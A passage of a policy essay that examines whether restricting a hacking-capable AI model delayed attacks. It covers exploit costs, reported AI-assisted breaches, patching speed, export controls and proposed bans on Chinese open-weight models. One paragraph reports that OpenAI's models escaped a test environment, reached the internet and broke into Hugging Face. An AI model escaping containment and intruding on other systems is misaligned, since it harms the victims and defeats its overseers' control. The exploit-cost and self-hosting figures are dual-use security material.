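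Withholding Mythos Preview accounts for only part of those five months. From June to September, except during the 19 days of the export order, anyone could buy Fable 5, but its safeguards kept criminals from using its hacking capability. Criminals had no unguarded substitute because Z.ai had not finished one. They would have had the capability five months earlier if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, but selling the model with safeguards as strong as Fable 5's might have shortened that delay only a little.

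The restricted release may also have slowed Z.ai by keeping it from training on Mythos Preview's outputs. That effect is hard to measure, because Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 largely through practice and could also have trained it on Fable 5's outputs once that model was on sale.

### What an exploit costs

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox in October. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users, so for a while anyone can see the flaws in the version people are still running. Epoch AI reports that the model turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required one click from the victim.

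Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site, gives a much lower figure. It reports that Anthropic found a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. AI systems write the site's articles and nobody reads them before publication, so this figure deserves less trust than Epoch AI's. The figure also covers only one success and may leave out the cost of failed attempts. Still, the computing cost would hardly deter a criminal at either price.

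An attacker who wants privacy has to pay more. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, storing them in memory would take six H200 chips, which would cost $180,000 at a hypothetical $30,000 per chip. Renting is far cheaper. A programmer estimates on the blog jyn.dev that $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware could run the Flash version at home.

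### Reported attacks

The most serious reported case is in South Korea. As of late July, the country's financial sector had reported no major incident of hacking by autonomous AI, according to The Korea Times (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that hackers breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions over several days in late September and early October. They cite unnamed public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for AI-assisted security testing, powered by a DeepSeek model.

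The breaches are better established than the attackers' use of a DeepSeek model, which rests on those reports. Even if the reports are right, the case is little evidence about GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview, because the model came from DeepSeek. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the frontier. The case would suggest that attackers can do serious damage without the most capable models, in which case withholding Mythos Preview could not have prevented that damage.

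In a second case, researchers at the security company Dream found in August that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The attack came before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its own closed models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in one of the year's best-known intrusions. Restricting who can use a model does not prevent this kind of accident at the company that made it.

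Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued on 6 October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models, as Blanco recounts. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims often take more than a month to notice a break-in, and they may never learn which model the attacker used.

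### What defenders did with the time

Defenders taking part in Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview was announced. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Glasswing, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of its usual security testing in under three weeks.

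It is much less clear how many of those flaws have been fixed, because someone has to write and install each fix. Publishing a flaw can even help attackers before it is fixed, and Epoch AI's Firefox test suggests they can exploit it cheaply. There is no public count of how many of the 10,000 flaws remained unfixed on ordinary computers when GLM-5.3 came out.

Firefox is close to the best case, because it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it. Even so, among the fixes Anthropic studied, the median gap between a fix's publication and its release to users was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes are ready at random times and go out with the next update, the average wait should fall from about 15 days to three or four. Epoch AI's test shows why a shorter wait matters, but a hospital with old equipment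 cannot make the same change nearly as easily.

The gains also went first to the organisations that Anthropic had chosen. Small software projects had to wait, and some of their help then came from the Chinese company Z.ai. When it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Some were in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers.

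Five months was therefore long enough to find many of the flaws that a model like Mythos Preview could exploit, but not to change how quickly most organisations install fixes. If Epoch AI is right that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, much of the search may not have needed an exclusive model. It did need money and people, which governments could have supplied sooner.

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while drawing governments' money and attention away from better infrastructure. The warning about infrastructure fits what happened with updates. But the restricted release didn't cause that neglect, and Glasswing paid for defensive work that might not have happened otherwise.

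### Which controls can still act

Khawam argues that the timing of export controls matters, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. The controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints".

American law has never done much to restrict published weights, and even the short-lived January 2025 rule exempted them. A stricter rule would not have covered GLM-5.3, because export controls apply to technology from the United States. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 despite being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it.

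The controls that could still have mattered cover chips, rented computing, the outputs of closed models and unpublished weights. They all act before a model's weights are published, so they don't restrict anyone who already has a copy of GLM-5.3.

A government can also control access to a closed model, as the Commerce Department tried to do in June. That order failed partly because Anthropic did not know who its customers were. A future order could be narrower if companies checked the identity of customers who wanted the most dangerous abilities. It would also need a stronger legal basis, because the June order treated access to a hosted model as an export, although BIS had advised for years that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

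Even a permanent licence requirement for Mythos Preview would have kept its hacking skills exclusive for only about five months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

### Banning Chinese models

Neither export law nor Anthropic's restrictions could restrict GLM-5.3, so some Americans want to ban Chinese open-weight models. By August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. The House committees found that American businesses widely use Chinese models because the models are cheap and easy to adapt, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees recommend building American alternatives and finding out which models are already in use.

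A ban could serve some purposes better than others. It could keep American companies from depending on suppliers that answer to Beijing, which is the committees' main worry. They compare the problem to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to provide $5 billion to help remove. A ban could also deprive Chinese developers of American revenue.

It would do much less to prevent hacking, because criminals abroad can ignore American law and those in the United States are already breaking it. The government could order American websites and cloud companies to stop hosting the models, which would inconvenience amateurs, but copies would remain on foreign sites and private computers. Le Fil IA reported that unrestricted versions of GLM-5.3 were already circulating online by the end of September.

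Defenders would obey the ban, so they would lose access to Chinese models like GLM-5.2. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models because safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping. This is the best argument against a ban, but it is also a reason to give verified defenders American models that will do such work, so that they need Chinese ones less.

Critics of a ban also question its supporters' motives. Lawfare noted in July that cheap open models hurt the leading American companies' business, and repeated an anonymous source's claim that those companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. The companies' motives don't settle whether a ban would work. More usefully, the same article reported that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not think copying through distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. If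 he is right, neither a ban nor a crackdown on copying would stop Chinese labs from producing strong models.

Lambert had argued against restricting open weights since the week Mythos Preview was announced, but accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that hacking was a more immediate danger than the hypothetical risks people had raised about GPT-4. Someone can accept that danger and still oppose a ban, because the United States cannot decide alone what the rest of the world publishes.

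### When developers hold back

How far a capability spreads also depends on what the developers who have it choose to publish. Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 closed or held it back for longer than two weeks. In the earlier example, where defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, they would fix about 15 percent in two weeks.

Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October. Filtering has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, while anyone who wants to restore filtered knowledge has to supply it.

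The effect was small, however. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, which Moonshot had published in the summer, scored 33 percent on the same test, so the filtered model was still far more capable. K3.1 Pro also did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated networks. A model that is very good at programming may be able to work out much of what the filter removed. Moonshot's restraint also came after Z.ai had published a model trained specifically for hacking, and the most dangerous published model matters more to an attacker than the average one.

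The Chinese government could restrain every Chinese developer at once. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed this possibility in October in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* Beijing's reasons might have little to do with safety. The committees also report that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which suggests that developers want to earn more from models they used to give away.

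If Beijing closed off its best models, it would probably delay criminals' access to each new hacking capability by more than any American control on weights could. Attackers would keep the models they already have, but on Raschka's figures for December they would have to wait almost three months longer to download one with a new capability, because the best American open-weight model was that much further behind than the best Chinese one.
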